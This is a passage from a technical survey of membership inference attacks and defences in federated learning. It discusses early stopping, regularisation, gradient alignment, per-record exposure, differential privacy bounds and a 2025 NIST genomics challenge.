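A client that waits for the server to stop is relying on the party that can see the most. Ahmed, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *MemberShield*, put the decision in the clients' hands and combine early stopping with soft labels. Each client proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, it converts its one-hot labels into soft labels, once for the whole training set, and uses them in its local training.
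2. During local training, it compares the local model's validation accuracy with that of the global model.
3. If the local model fails to improve on the global model's accuracy for a set number of epochs, the client stops.

Suppose the global model classifies 76% of a client's validation patients correctly and the patience is three epochs. If the local model scores 75%, 76% and 74% after its first three epochs, training stops. The client does not need to guess in advance how many epochs to train, and it can train longer in early rounds, when the global model is still poor and local training helps more.

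The method combines soft labels, which limit the confidence that the client's model learns to give members of its training set, with early stopping, which limits how many times the model trains on them. Both measures are meant to reduce overfitting, to which Ahmed and colleagues attribute the differences between members and non-members. They tested the method on three datasets and four network architectures. According to *MemberShield*, the method protects better than earlier defences against all forms of membership inference, preserves more of the model's accuracy and shortens training, with only one setting to tune.

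The stopping rule probably works less well when clients have different kinds of data. If a hospital treats mostly one disease, its local model can improve on the global model for its validation patients simply by adapting to that disease. Local training then continues, even though the local model becomes easier to distinguish from other hospitals' models. The hospital can't detect this by validating on its own patients, because the model is improving for them.

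Jiang and Shen object that MemberShield depends on the link between leakage and overfitting and offers no formal guarantee. They expect that attacks using parameters, many rounds or knowledge of the defence could still succeed. They did not test this on MemberShield, but it is consistent with the experiments of Bai and colleagues, in which strong trajectory attacks still worked against defences that each client applied separately. The objection also applies to early stopping in general, because a record can leave a trace in the first gradient that a client uploads.

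### Uploads before the stop

Early stopping does not remove models that the server already has. With a patience of ten rounds, the server receives ten more sets of uploads after the best round. It can release the earlier global model to outsiders, but it still holds the later uploads. A client that applies patience within its local training can discard the last few epochs and upload an earlier checkpoint, so the server never receives the later weights.

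How much stopping early weakens a trajectory attack depends on how much new evidence each round adds. In the earlier example, local training lowers the average member's loss by half a standard deviation more than a non-member's in every round. If the random variation is independent between rounds, stopping after 25 rounds instead of 100 cuts the membership advantage from 0.99 to 0.79. If the variation has a correlation of 0.25 between any two rounds, the advantage falls only from 0.38 to 0.36, because the later rounds would mostly have repeated evidence the server already had.

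This calculation keeps the difference between members and non-members constant. In real federations the difference often grows, and in Bai and colleagues' experiments it grew most after about round 60. Stopping before then could reduce leakage much more than calculated, because clients would not send the most revealing uploads.

### Small validation sets

Suppose a clinic with 200 patients holds back 40 for validation and has to choose between the middle checkpoint, which is right about 76% of new patients, and the final one, which is right about 75%. If exactly one of the two checkpoints is right for 10% of patients, the final checkpoint will look better on those 40 about four times in ten, counting ties as half. The clinic would then publish a model with an advantage of 0.25 instead of 0.16. Even with 1,000 validation patients, it would make this mistake about one time in six.

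Waiting longer for validation performance to improve before stopping makes it less likely that a chance dip ends training too soon, but it also allows more overfitting. Holding back more patients for validation makes the results more reliable but leaves fewer for training, and a model trained on fewer records tends to leak more about each of them. Clinics can reduce the noise by combining their validation results, provided that their patients are similar enough for one stopping time to suit them all.

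### Unequal protection between records

Even a perfectly measured stopping time suits some records better than others. Song and Mittal used a model's output on each record to estimate the probability that the record was a member, and found that these probabilities varied widely within the same training set. In their comparison with early stopping they, like Tang and colleagues, report only an attack's average accuracy, which can hide these differences.

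Suppose again that a quarter of the clinic's patients have an unusual form of the disease. At the middle checkpoint, the classifier might recognise every typical patient, 68% of the unusual patients it trained on and 4% of the other unusual patients. Its overall accuracies would be the same as before, 92% on patients it trained on and 76% on others. The advantage is zero for typical patients and 0.64 for unusual ones, so the average of 0.16 greatly understates the risk to unusual patients.

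The model may fit some unusual records quickly from the start. In the linear model at the beginning of this section, every feature had the value 1 in the patients who had it. If the value is $x$ instead, each step covers a fraction $\eta s x^2$ of the remaining distance. The model therefore learns a feature that occurs in one patient out of 200 with a value of 10 at the same rate as a feature with a value of 1 that half of the patients share. After 50 steps, it has fitted 99% of what is peculiar to that one patient. Stopping early enough to protect this patient would also prevent the model from learning the pattern that makes it useful. Rescaling the features or limiting the size of each record's gradient would slow the fitting of this patient's record.

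## Membership leakage that does not depend on overfitting

Weight decay, dropout and early stopping are all meant to narrow the generalisation gap, but a client that closes the gap can still leak membership information through the models it uploads. Yeom and colleagues showed this by constructing a training procedure that keeps the gap almost unchanged and still reveals every member of the training set.

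### A hidden list of members

The procedure requires whoever writes the training software to collude with the attacker by sharing $k$ secret keys. Each key turns any record into an input that looks like random noise and assigns that input a random-looking class.

1. The software trains an ordinary classifier on the client's records.
2. For every training record and every key, it makes the model answer the scrambled input with the assigned class. The model treats all other inputs normally.
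3. To test a candidate, the attacker scrambles it with each key, queries the model and answers "member" if all $k$ classes match.

Members always match. With ten classes and five keys, a non-member matches by chance with probability 1 in 100,000, so the membership advantage is almost exactly 1.

The gap hardly changes because developers measure it on real records, which almost never match scrambled ones. Yeom and colleagues also built a practical version that adds the scrambled records to the training set. Image networks trained this way leaked membership information and lost very little accuracy.

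Non-malicious software does not do this, so the construction is not evidence of how much ordinary models leak. It does show that measuring the gap cannot prove a model is safe. In a federation, the organisation that runs the server often supplies the clients' training software too, so a client may have to trust code it did not write.

### Exposed records in honestly trained models

Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, looked for leakage in models that no one had tampered with and that performed about equally well on training and test records. Their attack targets only records that have few close neighbours in a neural network's representation of their features. It then trains reference models without the chosen record and checks whether the target model's output on that record would be unusual for a model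 that had never trained on it.

| Data | Records attacked | Share of models in which the attack identified them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 images | 73.9% | 93.4% |
| Cancer diagnoses | 5 patients | 3.2% | 88.9% |
| Census income | 13 people | 5.2% | 73.9% |

The 16 images came from a pool of 20,000, so fewer than one image in a thousand was this exposed, and an average over all records would have hidden them. Weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 did not protect all of them. The attack still identified one image in 34% of the models, with no false positives.

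The attacker did not always need to query the target record. For one person in the census data, the direct attack never succeeded, but an attack that queried other, carefully chosen records identified the person with 100% precision in about 15% of the models. Long and colleagues attribute both results to a record's unique influence, meaning that adding the record to the training set changes the model's outputs in a way that adding any other record would not.

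Whether this counts as leakage without overfitting depends on the definition of overfitting. The average gap in these models was small, but if a model is unusually confident about one image only when it has trained on that image, it has overfitted to that image. A clinic can easily measure the average gap, but to measure the gap for one patient, it would have to train many models, some with that patient's data and some without.

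### Outliers within their class

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, by Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, examines which records remain exposed after ordinary defences. The researchers trained a fully connected network on the 100-class purchase data and two image networks on CIFAR-10. They applied several defences and attacked the resulting models using thresholds on the loss and on the entropy of the output. The table shows some results for the purchase network and the smaller image network, a DenseNet.

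| Data and defence | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, none | 97.8% | 87.5% | 0.139 |
| Purchases, early stopping | 96.9% | 89.6% | 0.104 |
| Purchases, weight decay | 92.6% | 88.4% | 0.049 |
| Purchases, weight decay and dropout | 90.0% | 87.1% | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 99.97% | 87.9% | 0.221 |
| CIFAR-10, early stopping | 99.97% | 87.9% | 0.220 |
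| CIFAR-10, weight decay | 99.99% | 91.5% | 0.191 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay and dropout | 99.85% | 91.8% | 0.154 |

Khalil and colleagues then took the most accurate image network, the one with weight decay and dropout, and examined the members that an attack flagged at a false positive rate of 1%. On a map of the network's internal features, most of these pictures lay at the edges of their class. They included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large sky and a man on a horse. The researchers also highlighted the pixels behind each decision and found that the network relied on the animal or vehicle in typical pictures, but often on incidental details in the flagged ones, such as the net in front of the cat or the people riding on a truck.

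The finding agrees with Long and colleagues' choice of targets, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The network used as the example of good generalisation still has an accuracy gap of 8 points, so guessing that every correctly classified picture is a member, and every other picture is not, already gives an advantage of 0.08. The paper also doesn't report a true positive rate for the flagged pictures. If the attack flagged little more than 1% of the members, it would have flagged many of them by chance.

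As a defence before anyone knows which records are exposed, a developer can try weight decay with dropout, data augmentation, training on easy records first or averaging several models. Once the exposed records are known, the developer can retrain without them or use machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a finished model. This paper also introduces a defence that mixes the model's output on an unusual record with the typical output for its predicted class. On the network with weight decay and dropout, this halved the membership advantage from 0.154 to 0.077 without changing test accuracy.

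These remedies work better for a company that sells access to a finished model than for a federation. In a federation, the server and the clients have the parameters, so they can compute the original output and ignore the mixed one. Unlearning does not erase the uploads that the server already holds. Retraining without unusual patients protects them, but the new model may fail on similar patients.

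### Gradient alignment before overfitting

The server can also find evidence of membership before the model has fitted its training records, because the average gradient that a client uploads includes the gradient of every record in that client's training set from the first round onward.

Suppose a model predicts an outcome as $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, starts with both parameters at zero and uses half the squared error as its loss. Four patients all have an outcome of 1, so the starting model has a loss of 0.5 on each of them. At this starting point, a patient's gradient is simply $-x$. The client trains on A and B only, with a learning rate of 0.1:

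| Patient | Member | Features | Gradient | Cosine similarity to the uploaded gradient | Loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.71 | 0.451 |
| B | yes | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.71 | 0.451 |
| C | no | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.500 |
| D | no | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.405 |

The uploaded gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). After the step, the average loss is 0.451 on the members and 0.453 on the others, so there is practically no gap. Yet the upload already points towards the gradients of A and B and is at a right angle to C's. It also points in exactly the same direction as D's, so a server that relied on alignment would wrongly classify D as a member.

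Such coincidences are common with two parameters and rare with millions. If the gradients of $n$ members have the same length and are at right angles to one another, each has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to their average. If a non-member's gradient points in a random direction among $d$ parameters, its similarity to that average has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 1,000 records and 10 million parameters, a member's similarity is 0.032, about 100 times the typical size of a non-member's, which is about 0.0003.

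Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Passive Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Against Overparameterized Models*, observed that real gradients can behave almost like random directions in large image networks near parameters that generalise well. They used this to build an attack that only reads the messages between the server and one client and needs no private records. The attack became more effective when they made a network more overparameterised without changing its architecture. Tan and colleagues had found that wider networks can leak less at the same validation error, but their attacks used only the losses of finished models.

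It is less certain how far the observation extends. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of privacy attacks, illustrates it with gradients from an AlexNet after 250 epochs on CIFAR-100. That combination overfitted heavily in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, so it is a poor example of a network that generalises well. Early in training, images of the same class can also move the parameters in similar directions, so alignment may then reveal a client's mix of classes more clearly than its individual records.

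The members' gradients also differ in length, and the longest ones dominate the average. If 99 patients have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 10, all at right angles, the similarity to the average is 0.71 for that patient and 0.07 for each of the others. A patient's gradient is long when the model predicts that patient badly, so alignment tends to expose unusual patients most, just as overfitting does.

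Even the first training step lowers the loss, on average, slightly more on members than on new records. A clinic would not notice this difference by comparing training and validation accuracy. A dishonest server that manipulates the model it sends out can learn in a single round whether a client holds a particular record, as Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues showed in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022).

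### The case for reducing overfitting first

Overfitting can still be the main cause of leakage in practice, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* argues. LiRA lost much of its advantage when developers used standard measures against overfitting or started from a pretrained network, and the models were no less accurate. The paper also made the attack harder than usual by requiring the attacker to set thresholds on shadow models and by making members a minority of the candidates. LiRA's precision, which was close to perfect in earlier evaluations, then fell substantially on models that generalised well.

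Khalil and colleagues' results on the purchase data support the argument that regularization reduces membership leakage with little loss of accuracy. Weight decay cut the membership advantage by about two thirds and raised test accuracy by nearly a point. Weight decay and dropout together cut the advantage by almost three quarters and lowered test accuracy by 0.4 points. Differential privacy cut it by 95%, but test accuracy dropped to 61%.

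A clinic that has done nothing about overfitting should therefore start by reducing it. But these results are averages over records, from attacks on finished models. The gap between training and test accuracy is also an imprecise predictor of average leakage, since the ResNet and DenseNet that Nasr and colleagues attacked had similar gaps but leaked different amounts.

### The most exposed records

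Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, measured how far average leakage can be from the worst case. They used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture, they set a separate LiRA threshold that would wrongly flag it as a training picture in at most 0.1% of the networks that had not trained on it. They then counted how often the attack correctly flagged it in the networks that had.

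The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed picture, but the usual evaluation, which pools all pictures, gives a true positive rate of 4% at the same false positive rate. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled (people labelled as a truck), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land). Even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is an average over members, so a clinic could lower it by adding typical patients to its training set, without making any unusual patient safer.

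Training 20,000 networks to test each defence would be impractical. Aerni and colleagues needed only 64 per defence because they planted 500 canaries, which are records that imitate the most exposed ones. In most tests, the canaries were pictures with random wrong labels. A network can confidently give such a picture its wrong label only if it has memorised the picture.

They tested five defences, all tuned to keep at least 88% accuracy. The true positive rate on the canaries was between twice and more than 50 times the rate on ordinary pictures:

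- HAMP deliberately obscures the model's confidence when someone queries it, and LiRA found only 2.1% of ordinary members. An attack that used only the predicted labels found almost three times as many.
- SELENA exposed 13.8% of mislabelled pictures, but 52.7% when the training data could also contain a correctly labelled copy.
- A student network that trained only on synthetic pictures looked like one of the safest on average. The attack nevertheless identified 72.2% of the mislabelled pictures in the teacher's training set.
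- Networks that learned their features from unlabelled pictures ignored wrong labels but memorised unusual images. An attack on those features found up to 65% of them.

RelaxLoss, the fifth defence, also failed to protect the canaries. The result for synthetic pictures matters for federated learning because Zhang and colleagues' defence also trains the uploaded model on synthetic records, and they judged it only by average attack accuracy.

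DP-SGD with very little noise gave the best protection. At 91% accuracy, it exposed less than a fifth as many canaries as any of the five defences with similar accuracy. Two defences were slightly more accurate, at 92% to 93%, but leaked much more, and DP-SGD also protected the canaries poorly when the researchers raised its accuracy to about 92%. Aerni and colleagues suspect that some leakage is unavoidable at that level. They cite Feldman's proof that when a dataset contains many rare cases, a classifier must memorise some of them to reach the best possible accuracy.

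All of these tests used CIFAR-10, and the attackers targeting DP-SGD models saw only the final model. In Bai and colleagues' federation, DP-SGD with light noise did not stop an attack that used uploads from many rounds.

### Differential privacy and its bound

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including the most unusual one. A training procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record, and for any set $M$ of possible models,

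$$\Pr[\text{train}(S) \in M] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{train}(S') \in M]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Many methods, including DP-SGD, satisfy a slightly weaker version that adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side. In the example with 100 patients, a DP-SGD gradient cap of 1 would reduce the unusual patient's similarity to the upload from 0.71 to 0.10 before the client adds any noise.

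The definition limits any attack, because the attacker's answer depends on the trained model. An attack cannot flag a record more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as often when the record is a member as when it is not:

$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides gives an advantage of at most $(e^\varepsilon - 1)\,\text{FPR}$. Since no rate exceeds 1, the advantage is at most $e^\varepsilon - 1$, which is Yeom and colleagues' bound. This bound reaches 1 at $\varepsilon = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. Above that value, it gives no information, because no attack can have an advantage greater than 1.

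*That which we call private* (2019) uses the same inequality more carefully. The false positive rate must be at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ times the true positive rate, so the advantage is at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, which always stays below 1. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020), by Humphries and colleagues, tightens the bound again. One way to derive their result is to apply the definition to the answer "non-member" as well:

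$$1 - \text{FPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \text{TPR})$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $1 + \text{advantage} \leq e^\varepsilon(1 - \text{advantage})$, and therefore

$$\text{advantage} \leq \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

With $\delta$, the numerator becomes $e^\varepsilon - 1 + 2\delta$. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some attacks reach this limit exactly, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. The table compares the three bounds for $\delta = 0$:

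| $\varepsilon$ | Yeom and colleagues | *That which we call private* | Humphries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.69 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10 | no limit | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

*Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) expresses the guarantee as a probability. If an attacker starts with a 50% probability that a record is a member, seeing the model can raise it to at most $1/(1 + e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$. In general, seeing the model can multiply the odds of membership by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so if only 1% of the candidates are members, the probability stays below 3% at $\varepsilon = 1$.

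At $\varepsilon = 10$ the guarantee is practically worthless, yet the accurate DP-SGD network in Aerni and colleagues' study resisted their attacks with an $\varepsilon$ above 100 million. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) offers an explanation. Differential privacy has to hold even against an attacker who knows every other training record. Suppose a hospital publishes only whether its number of diabetic patients is odd or even. Someone who knows every patient's diagnosis but one can work out the last, so the release has no finite $\varepsilon$, but someone who doesn't know the other diagnoses learns almost nothing. Real attackers usually know much less than the definition assumes, but a client that relies on this has no guarantee.

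### The 2025 genomics challenge

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicly tested differential privacy by inviting teams to attack federated models trained on genetic data, on the assumption that the central server is untrustworthy. In the first problem, four clients trained networks to predict the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. NIST released the clients' models without protection, with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 200$, and with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 10$.

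In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, De Carvalho Bertoli (2026) describes the attack that scored highest against the first two versions. The attacker could query each client's model and knew which records one colluding client had used. The attack combined eight signals from the models' probabilities and losses to assign each of 73 test records to a client or to none. Random assignment would be right about 26% of the time.

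De Carvalho Bertoli also measured the true positive rate on the colluding client's model, and compared the attack with a simplified LiRA that needs no shadow models. A separate simulation of 50 federation rounds showed how accurate the protected classifiers would be on new plants:

| Protection | Test records assigned correctly | TPR at an FPR of at most 1%, combined attack | TPR at an FPR of at most 1%, simplified LiRA | Classifier's accuracy |
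|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 46% | 92% | about 93% |
| $\varepsilon = 200$ | 38.4% | 31% | 0% | 80–85% |
| $\varepsilon = 10$ | 24.7% | 0% | 0% | 16–47% |

With $\varepsilon = 200$, the classifier remained useful and leaked less, though the simplified LiRA alone would have missed the remaining leak. With $\varepsilon = 10$, both attacks failed, but the classifier did little better than guessing among the four colours, which would be right about a quarter of the time.

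The samples are small. The attack assigned 39, 28 and 18 of the 73 records correctly, so the overall decline is clear, but either drop alone could be due to chance. The true positive rates are based on only 13 members. The unprotected network also used a different optimiser and kind of normalisation from the protected ones, so noise may not explain the whole difference in results.

According to NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026), the three versions differed greatly in usefulness but resisted the most successful membership attacks about equally well. The best attack on the most vulnerable client succeeded 80% of the time. While preparing the challenge, the challenge organisers had also found that membership attacks still worked on models too noisy to do their task.

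This is hard to reconcile with the contest scores that de Carvalho Bertoli lists, where no attack on the $\varepsilon = 10$ models got more than 27.4% of the records right. The two accounts may measure different things, since the contest score pools all clients while the 80% refers to one client. Neither account supports relying on $\varepsilon = 10$ here, because the noise either protected a classifier that had become useless or did not protect the members at all.

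Genetic data is an unusually hard case for differential privacy, which works best with many people and few measurements per person. Some clients had only about 50 records, each with thousands of variants. NIST recommends using public knowledge about the genome to greatly reduce the number of variables before training. Fewer variables would make the task easier, so training could tolerate more noise and clients could choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ while keeping the classifier useful.
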